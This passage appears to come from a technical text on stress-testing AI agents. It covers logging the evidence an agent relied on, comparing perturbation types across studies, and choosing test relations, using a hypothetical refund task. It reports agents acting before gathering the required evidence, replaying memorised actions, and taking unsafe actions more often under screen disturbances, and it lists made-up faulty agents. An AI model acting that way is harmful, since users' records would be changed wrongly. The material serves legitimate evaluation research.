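An agent that refunds only the headphones on 14 November has failed. It may have replayed an answer, read the first order and stopped, or misread the date. The final state is the same in each case, so the tester also has to log what the agent observed before it acted.

| Log from the 14 November run | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The agent refunds the headphones without opening any record | Remembered answer or fixed habit |
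| It opens the headphones order but not the keyboard order | Poor search |
| It reads both orders, the policy and the clock | Failure to apply what it read |
| It calculates the return period from 4 December | Remembered date, if 4 December appears nowhere in this version |

The clearest sign that an agent is relying on memory is its use of a value that exists only in the source task. Tuned agents sending old calls to renamed tools, and clicks landing where a button used to be, are the same kind of evidence.

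To be useful, the log has to record where each fact came from. SafeActBench keeps an "Evidence Ledger" that ties every established fact to the tool call that produced it and the record it describes. Reading $49.99 from one charge doesn't establish the amount of another, even if the two are equal. In 37.0% to 66.9% of the single-action runs in which an agent acted, it acted before it had all the required evidence. Once they had the evidence, nine of the ten combinations of model and agent program succeeded at least 93.2% of the time. This supports the objection that many failures come from incomplete investigation.

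The objection can also be tested by giving the agent the evidence. On 100 single-action cases, Lin and colleagues gave agents all the relevant records and a proposed action, and the agents judged the action correctly 95% to 99% of the time. When the same agents had to find the records and take the action themselves, they succeeded in 28% to 52% of cases. All the proposed actions were valid, so approving everything would have scored 100%, but the agents also rejected all 24 invalid actions in a separate check.

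The gap doesn't measure search alone, since the agents also had to construct the action. Another experiment supplied the proposed action in both conditions and used equal numbers of cases in which the agent should allow, block or defer it, so an agent that always allowed the action would have scored 33.3%. The gap in that experiment was only 5 to 13 points in four of the six complete comparisons, and invalid outputs distorted the other two.

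Some failures occur even when search succeeds. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, a memory system that retrieves passages from past conversations for GPT-4o mini. On questions that asked directly about the old fact, it retrieved the new statement 77.5% of the time, and when it did, it still answered 56.1% of the questions wrongly. These figures and LightMem's overall scores imply that it had retrieved the new statement in about two-thirds of its failures on these questions.

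A tester can rule out differences in search by replaying a run up to the decisive observation and changing only that observation. Both runs then share the same searches, so any difference in the next action must come from the changed observation or from ordinary randomness. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) uses a similar design, in which one fixed action leads to a reply that reports failure, success or nothing. It uses a custom environment because standard agent benchmarks don't supply alternative replies to the same action.

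Logging the agent's written reasoning can also help locate where a mistake entered. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) used pairs of histories that differed only in whether a log file was initially locked. When the researchers gave Qwen3-8B the reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 39 pairs. With the reasoning held fixed, changing the history affected whether it moved the file in at most two pairs. So, at least in that model, if the written reasoning already contains the old value, the agent went wrong before it chose its action.

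Even a complete log shows only what was available to the agent, not what it relied on. Pan and Chen test reliance by damaging a decisive record and then repairing it. As a control, they leave the damage in place and make the same kind of edit to an unrelated record. Across four model families, the correct repair raised the share of valid decisions by 18.6 percentage points more than the unrelated edit did. If both edits had helped equally, the models would have been reacting to the presence of an edit, not to the repaired record.

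## Which kinds of relation expose the most failures

Testers can rarely run every relation on every task, so it helps to know which ones expose the most failures. Relations can be compared by the drop in success rate, the number of tasks broken, the number of distinct faults exposed, or the number of failures per run, and these measures can rank them differently.

### Four ways to count

Suppose an agent solves all 100 tasks in a test suite every time, so run-to-run variation isn't a factor. The tester tries four changes, each of which applies to only some of the tasks. For example, changing the date matters only where a deadline decides the outcome. The tester runs each of those tasks with five dates, because a single date might miss the fault. The other three changes take one run per task.

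| Change | Tasks it fits | Follow-up runs | Success drop | Tasks broken | Distinct faults | Tasks broken per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock moved past a deadline | 10 | 50 | 60 points | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| Lists reordered | 80 | 80 | 20 points | 16 | 2 | 20 |
| Files renamed | 40 | 40 | 25 points | 10 | 2 | 25 |
| Pop-up added | 60 | 60 | 15 points | 9 | 5 | 15 |

Moving the clock and showing a pop-up each rank first on a different measure. The drop in success is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust the agent with deadlines, while a developer looking for things to fix will learn most from the pop-up. The size of the drop also depends on which tasks are counted. Moving the clock lowers success by 60 points on the ten tasks it applies to, but by only 6 points over the whole suite.

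Distinct faults are the hardest to count, because the tester has to read the logs and decide whether two failures have the same cause. Published studies of agents mostly report success rates.

### Environment changes against rewording

Few studies test several kinds of change on the same agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of environment changes and reworded instructions on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. It uses the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors and 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark in which agents browse the web, run code and read files to find an answer.

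The environment change made several edits at once, so the results can't separate the effect of renaming from that of reformatting. On τ-bench, it turned names such as "reservation_id" into "reservationId", rewrote 24-hour times as 12-hour times, put status values in capitals, and nested each tool reply inside another object. A wrapper translated renamed parameters back before each call ran.

Rabanser and colleagues divided each model's success rate after the change by its rate before, and capped the result at 1. Most models scored close to 1 on τ-bench and high on GAIA. Rewording the instruction revealed much clearer differences between the models. Most of the leading models lost little on τ-bench, but several models did much worse on the reworded GAIA questions. The researchers suggest that a reworded airline request still leads to a narrow set of tool calls, whereas a slightly different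 reading of a GAIA question can lead to a completely different web search.

This is good evidence that recent models cope with modest changes to names and formats. It's weaker evidence that environment changes in general expose fewer failures than rewording, because the two kinds of change were not equally strong. For example, "reservationId" carries the same information as "reservation_id". The main experiments used the medium level of environment change, and Rabanser and colleagues note that their changes cover only a small part of what agents meet in practice. The changes did not include redesigned databases, new versions of a service or shifting document layouts.

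Their severe level also abbreviates names, but one abbreviation might mislead a competent agent. It replaces "basic_economy" with "Y", which airlines normally use for full-fare economy, so a failure there could be the tester's mistake.

The GAIA comparison also isolates the effect of environment changes less well than the τ-bench one. Its "environment" version is partly a mild rewording, because it edits the question as well as the tool replies, for instance by removing capitals, adding "please" and "thank you", and writing out a date in words.

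Some of the loss from rewording may come from changed meanings. GPT-4o wrote the new instructions, and the researchers describe a filter that discards versions shorter than ten characters, which would not catch a change of meaning. In one example, a customer who "would like to depart after 11 AM" becomes one who wants "nothing before 11 AM", and an agent could reasonably treat a preference and a requirement differently. The main results did not use the level of rewording that this example comes from, but GPT-4o wrote the instructions at both levels.

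### Interface noise by type and platform

*RealGUINoise* compares many more kinds of change, with 42 types of screen disturbance in four categories. It tested five agents on 172 web tasks and two agents on 35 phone tasks. Each agent tried the clean and the disturbed version of a task three times, and a task counted as solved if at least one of the three tries succeeded.

The table shows the loss as a percentage of the clean success rate. It also shows how much the agents' trajectories changed, measured as the number of steps to add, remove or replace to turn one run into the other, divided by the length of the clean run.

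| Category | What it changes | Loss of success | Change in trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | When things appear, such as an incoming call or a delay | 35.3% | 1.06 |
| Logical | What the content seems to mean, such as a contradictory label | 26.7% | 0.96 |
| Behavioural | How controls respond, such as an unexpected event after a click | 23.1% | 0.80 |
| Visual | How things look, such as small text or a cookie banner | 16.0% | 1.15 |

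Visual changes altered the agents' trajectories most and their success least. Part of the change in trajectory is probably ordinary variation, since Rabanser and colleagues found that agents repeating an identical task often chose similar actions in a different order. A tester therefore needs to measure how much two clean runs differ to judge how much of the 1.15 the disturbance caused.

Losses for individual types ranged from almost none, for a greyscale blur, to 100%, for incoming calls, notifications and a web page embedded in another. These extremes are based on very few tasks. The 35 phone tasks cover seven types, or five per type, and both phone agents solved only 40% of the clean tasks, so a 100% loss could mean that each agent went from about two solved tasks to none. The 172 web tasks cover 39 types, or four to five per type.

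The phone agents lost a larger share of their success rate than most of the web agents. AppAgent's success rate fell from 40.0% to 8.6%, a relative loss of 78.6%, and Mobile-Agent-E's fell from 40.0% to 25.7%, a relative loss of 35.8%. The web agents lost between 13.8% and 42.9%. The agents, apps and disturbances differed between platforms, so these results aren't evidence that phones are inherently harder.

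Relative losses also rank agents differently from losses in points, as two of the web agents show.

| Agent | Clean | Disturbed | Drop in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Operating Computer | 85.6% | 71.4% | 14.2 | 16.6% |
| WebVoyager | 31.3% | 17.9% | 13.4 | 42.9% |

Counting the best of three tries distorts the comparison further, understating the drop for strong agents and exaggerating it for weak ones. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)³. An agent that falls from 80% to 50% per try appears to fall from 99.2% to 87.5%, a drop of about 12 points instead of 30. One that falls from 30% to 10% per try appears to fall from 65.7% to 27.1%, a drop of about 39 points instead of 20.

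How an agent picks its target may also matter. Under visual noise, the three agents that click on screen coordinates lost 6.6% to 12.5% of their success, while the three that first identify a button or field lost 20.0% to 62.5%. OpenManus, which received no screenshots, lost 6.2%. The agents differed in many other ways, and the researchers treat the pattern as exploratory.

Disturbances also made agents less safe. For Claude Computer Use, the share of runs without an unsafe action fell from 98.6% to 78.6%. A tester who checked only whether agents completed their tasks would miss these failures.

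### Varying several factors at once

Changing one thing at a time makes failures easier to explain, but it can leave most of the environment familiar to the agent. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) built a real version of the replayer, the hypothetical agent that always repeats the same refund. They recorded the clicks, taps and typing from a leading model's successful runs and wrote a script of about 1 MB that repeats them without looking at the screen.

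| Benchmark | Leading model | Replay script |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (phone tasks) | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld (phone tasks with a varying environment) | 45.7% | 6.9% |

OSWorld and MobileWorld start each task from the same state every time, so a script that replays a stored successful try always succeeds, apart from technical glitches. If a model gets k tries at each task and the script stores a successful one if there is one, the script's expected success rate is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ averaged over the tasks, where p is the model's chance of success on a single try at a task. This is the model's best-of-k score. D'Oro and colleagues object to scoring agents by best-of-k for this reason, and also because a failed try can change the user's records before a later one succeeds.

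DigiWorld, the researchers' own benchmark, has 15 Android apps and varies the task details (such as whom to pay and how much), the stored data, the visual theme and the starting screen. These combine into more than 3.2 million versions. Before any agent runs, a program discards impossible versions, such as those that require a payment larger than the account balance, and versions in which the task is already complete.

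The script's collapse shows that memorised actions mostly fail when everything varies together. The script still succeeded on a few simple tasks, such as logging out, where the right button never moves. To see how much each factor mattered, the researchers compared pairs of versions that differed in only one factor. The table gives the average absolute difference in Claude Opus 4.6's success rate.

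| Factor | Average difference | Largest factor in |
|---|---|---|
| Task details | 18.6 points | 11 of 15 apps |
| Stored data | 17.1 points | 3 apps |
| Theme | 16.1 points | 1 app |
| Starting screen | 14.4 points | No app |

No factor dominates. Results varied more between apps than between factors, with 5 to 11 points in a shopping app called QwikShop and 24 to 35 points in the video app.

These figures average the size of the difference in success within each pair, regardless of direction. If a new theme raised success by 16 points in half the pairs and lowered it by 16 in the other half, the average difference would be 16 points but the success drop would be zero. Chance also increases the figures. For a task that an agent solves half the time, two sets of 20 runs would differ by about 13 points on average even if the versions were identical. Chance matters less for tasks that the agent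 nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

Testing several changes together can also use runs more efficiently. Suppose a tester has 320 runs to test three changes. Testing them one at a time requires four versions, including the original, with 80 runs each, so each change gets a comparison of 80 runs with 80. If the tester instead runs all eight combinations 40 times each, each change is present in half of the runs, so each comparison is 160 runs with 160. The combinations can also reveal faults that need two changes at once, such as small text that becomes unreadable only in a dark theme. However, each estimate is then an average over versions with and without the other changes.

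Whatever the design, uncertainty estimates have to account for the choice of tasks as well as variation between runs. In simulations by D'Oro and colleagues, 95% confidence intervals contained the true success rate 17% of the time when they accounted only for variation between runs, 56% when they also accounted for which versions the agent received, and 95% when they accounted for the choice of tasks as well. A ranking of relations based on thousands of runs over a handful of tasks can therefore look far more certain than it is.

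### Results across studies

The next table lists results from studies that mostly tested one kind of change. The last column is the drop in success rate, in percentage points, so a negative number means the agent did better after the change.

| Change | Study and environment | Models | Year | Success drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions renamed with synonyms | Gu and colleagues, online shop | AgentLM-70b | 2026 | 47.9 |
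| Actions renamed with synonyms | Gu and colleagues, online shop | GPT-4o mini | 2026 | 4.0 |
| Tools renamed | Ma and colleagues, satellite images | EO-Gym-4B | 2026 | −1 |
| Names in code changed | Drăgoi, Java projects | Claude Code | 2026 | −2.6 (tests passed) |
| Mixed code rewrites | Mahmud and colleagues, software repair | Four models | 2026 | Up to 6.7 |
| Dark theme | Ullrich and colleagues, simulated apps | UI-TARS-1.5 | 2025 | 36 |
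| Dark theme | Ullrich and colleagues, simulated apps | GPT-4o | 2025 | −3 |
| 70% zoom | Wang and colleagues, single clicks | Three 7-billion-parameter models | 2026 | 5.2 |
| Shuffled buttons, new style | Wang and colleagues, single clicks | Three 7-billion-parameter models | 2026 | 1.2 |
| Site and request in Amharic | Monjur and colleagues, six websites | GPT-OSS-20B | 2026 | 33.3 |
| Site and request in Amharic | Monjur and colleagues, six websites | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2026 | 7.3 |
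| Extra files | Niu and colleagues, office and coding work | Claude Opus 4.8 in five agent programs | 2026 | 1.7 to 20.1 (score out of 100) |
| Message notification | *AndroidReality*, phone apps | Six open models | 2026 | 60 |
| Decisive record withheld | Lin and colleagues, customer service and other areas | Three models | 2026 | Wrong action in 47% to 53% of runs |

Uniform date shifts have no row, because no published study appears to have tested them on agents.

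The drop varies at least as much within a kind of change as between kinds. Renaming produces anything from a small gain to a 48-point loss, and the dark theme produces anything from a small gain to a 36-point loss. A tester who knows only that a relation renames things can predict very little about how many failures it will expose.

Several differences between the studies prevent a direct ranking. One is the agents' starting success rate, which limits how far they can drop. Qwen2.5-VL solved 8% of Ullrich's tasks with the default design, so it could lose at most 8 points under any theme, while AgentLM-70b started at 50.2% and lost nearly all of it.

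The strength of the change can matter more than its kind. In the same online shop, GPT-5 mini lost 2 points when synonyms replaced the action names and about 35 when meaningless names replaced them. "Renaming" could therefore rank near the top or the bottom of the table for a single model, depending on the new names.

The largest drops also come mostly from small models, older models, or models tuned on one environment. Nobody has shown whether the strongest models of late 2026 would fail in the same way.

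An agent's input also determines which changes can affect it. UI-TARS-1.5 worked only from screenshots, so its 36-point drop under the dark theme is weak evidence that the theme would affect an agent that reads the list of page elements.

Finally, researchers choose which results to highlight. The row for message notifications, for example, is an extreme case.

The last row is harder to attribute to weak models, because it comes from three recent models that usually acted correctly when the record was available. Unlike the other rows, it measures failures in which the correct outcome changed but the agent did what would have been right before.

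### Choosing relations by how much they change

In 2004 Chen and colleagues concluded from case studies that good relations tend to make the program's two executions as different as possible, which offers one way to choose relations in advance. If a fault affects only some steps, two runs that follow the same steps may contain the same error, and their outputs can still agree. In the 1998 example of linear equations, swapping two equations exposed the fault because it made the program pick a different row to work from.

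For an agent, the closest equivalent of an execution is the trajectory. The figures from *RealGUINoise* are a rough test of this guidance, and the results are mixed. Among temporal, logical and behavioural noise, the categories that changed trajectories more also caused more failures. Visual noise, however, changed trajectories most and did the least harm. Four categories are too few to settle whether the guidance holds for agents, but an agent can clearly take a different trajectory and still reach the right result.

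Small changes can also expose faults. In *LLMORPH*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) describe the tool they used to study 36 text relations with about 560,000 tests. In one test, GPT-4o was told that glaciers form in areas called cirques and asked which features glaciers form, using only that sentence. It correctly answered "unknown", but answered "cirque" after the tool added random spaces to the text.

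The failure rate in that study averaged 18%, but Terragni reports rates of up to 80% for single relations. False alarms made up 0% to 70% of the violations that the researchers checked by hand, depending on the relation and task. A relation with a high failure rate can therefore find fewer genuine faults than one with a lower rate. For example, if 40% of a relation's tests fail and 70% of those failures are false alarms, it finds genuine faults in 12% of tests, which is fewer than a relation with a 15% failure rate and no false alarms.

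The researchers picked the 36 relations from a list of 191 because these were common, easy to understand, and either widely applicable or specific to a task, not because of how many failures they exposed. The study therefore can't show whether the other 155 would have exposed more.

Testers have more reason to drop relations that expose few failures when they test agents than when they test text tasks, because each agent test can take many more model calls. Cho and colleagues needed two or three calls per source input for text, while an agent may make dozens in a single run.

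### Searching for a good set

A tester can compare relations by the faults they catch instead of by how different they look. One method is to write several deliberately faulty agents that all pass the source task, then see which follow-up tasks expose each one. The table shows the results for the refund task.

| Faulty agent | Policy file renamed | Keyboard listed first | Clock at 15 December | Clock at 14 November |
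|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds the first order listed | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Repeats a memorised refund | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Checks only the first order listed | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Assumes that today is 4 December | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Finds the policy only under its old name, otherwise refuses | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Faulty agents caught | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

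A simple search starts with the relation that catches the most agents, then repeatedly adds the one that catches the most of those still undetected. Here it picks the 14 November clock, which catches four agents, and then the renamed policy file, which catches the fifth. The renamed file catches the fewest agents but is needed to catch all five. Keeping the two relations with the highest counts would have missed the fifth agent, because the 15 December clock, which ranks second, catches no agent that the 14 November clock misses.

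The result depends on which faults the tester thought of. Running a real agent on a pilot set of tasks can reveal others, but the tester then has to sort the failures by cause.

Researchers can also search for the most harmful version of one relation, as Zahran and colleagues did with dates. The worst dates they found probably did far more harm than a distant date picked at random would have. If a study searches for the worst version of one relation but not of another, the first will look better at exposing failures than it is.

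When the budget is limited, it may be better to spread runs unevenly. A tester with 16 relations could run each one 10 times, then give 20 more runs to the 8 with the largest drops, 40 more to the top 4, and 80 more to the top 2. This takes 640 runs, compared with 2,400 if all 16 relations got the 150 runs that the last two receive. At Bhardwaj's prices for complex tasks, this would cost $3,200 to $9,600 instead of $12,000 to $36,000. But ten runs are a crude first filter, and the method favours large drops over rare faults, so it could easily discard a relation like the renamed policy file.

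Choosing the relation with the largest measured drop in success rate also tends to overstate that drop. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time and a tester tries 20 relations that have no effect, with 100 follow-up runs each. The largest measured drop would average 7 or 8 percentage points by chance alone. The tester should therefore measure the chosen relations again, with new runs on tasks not used in the search.
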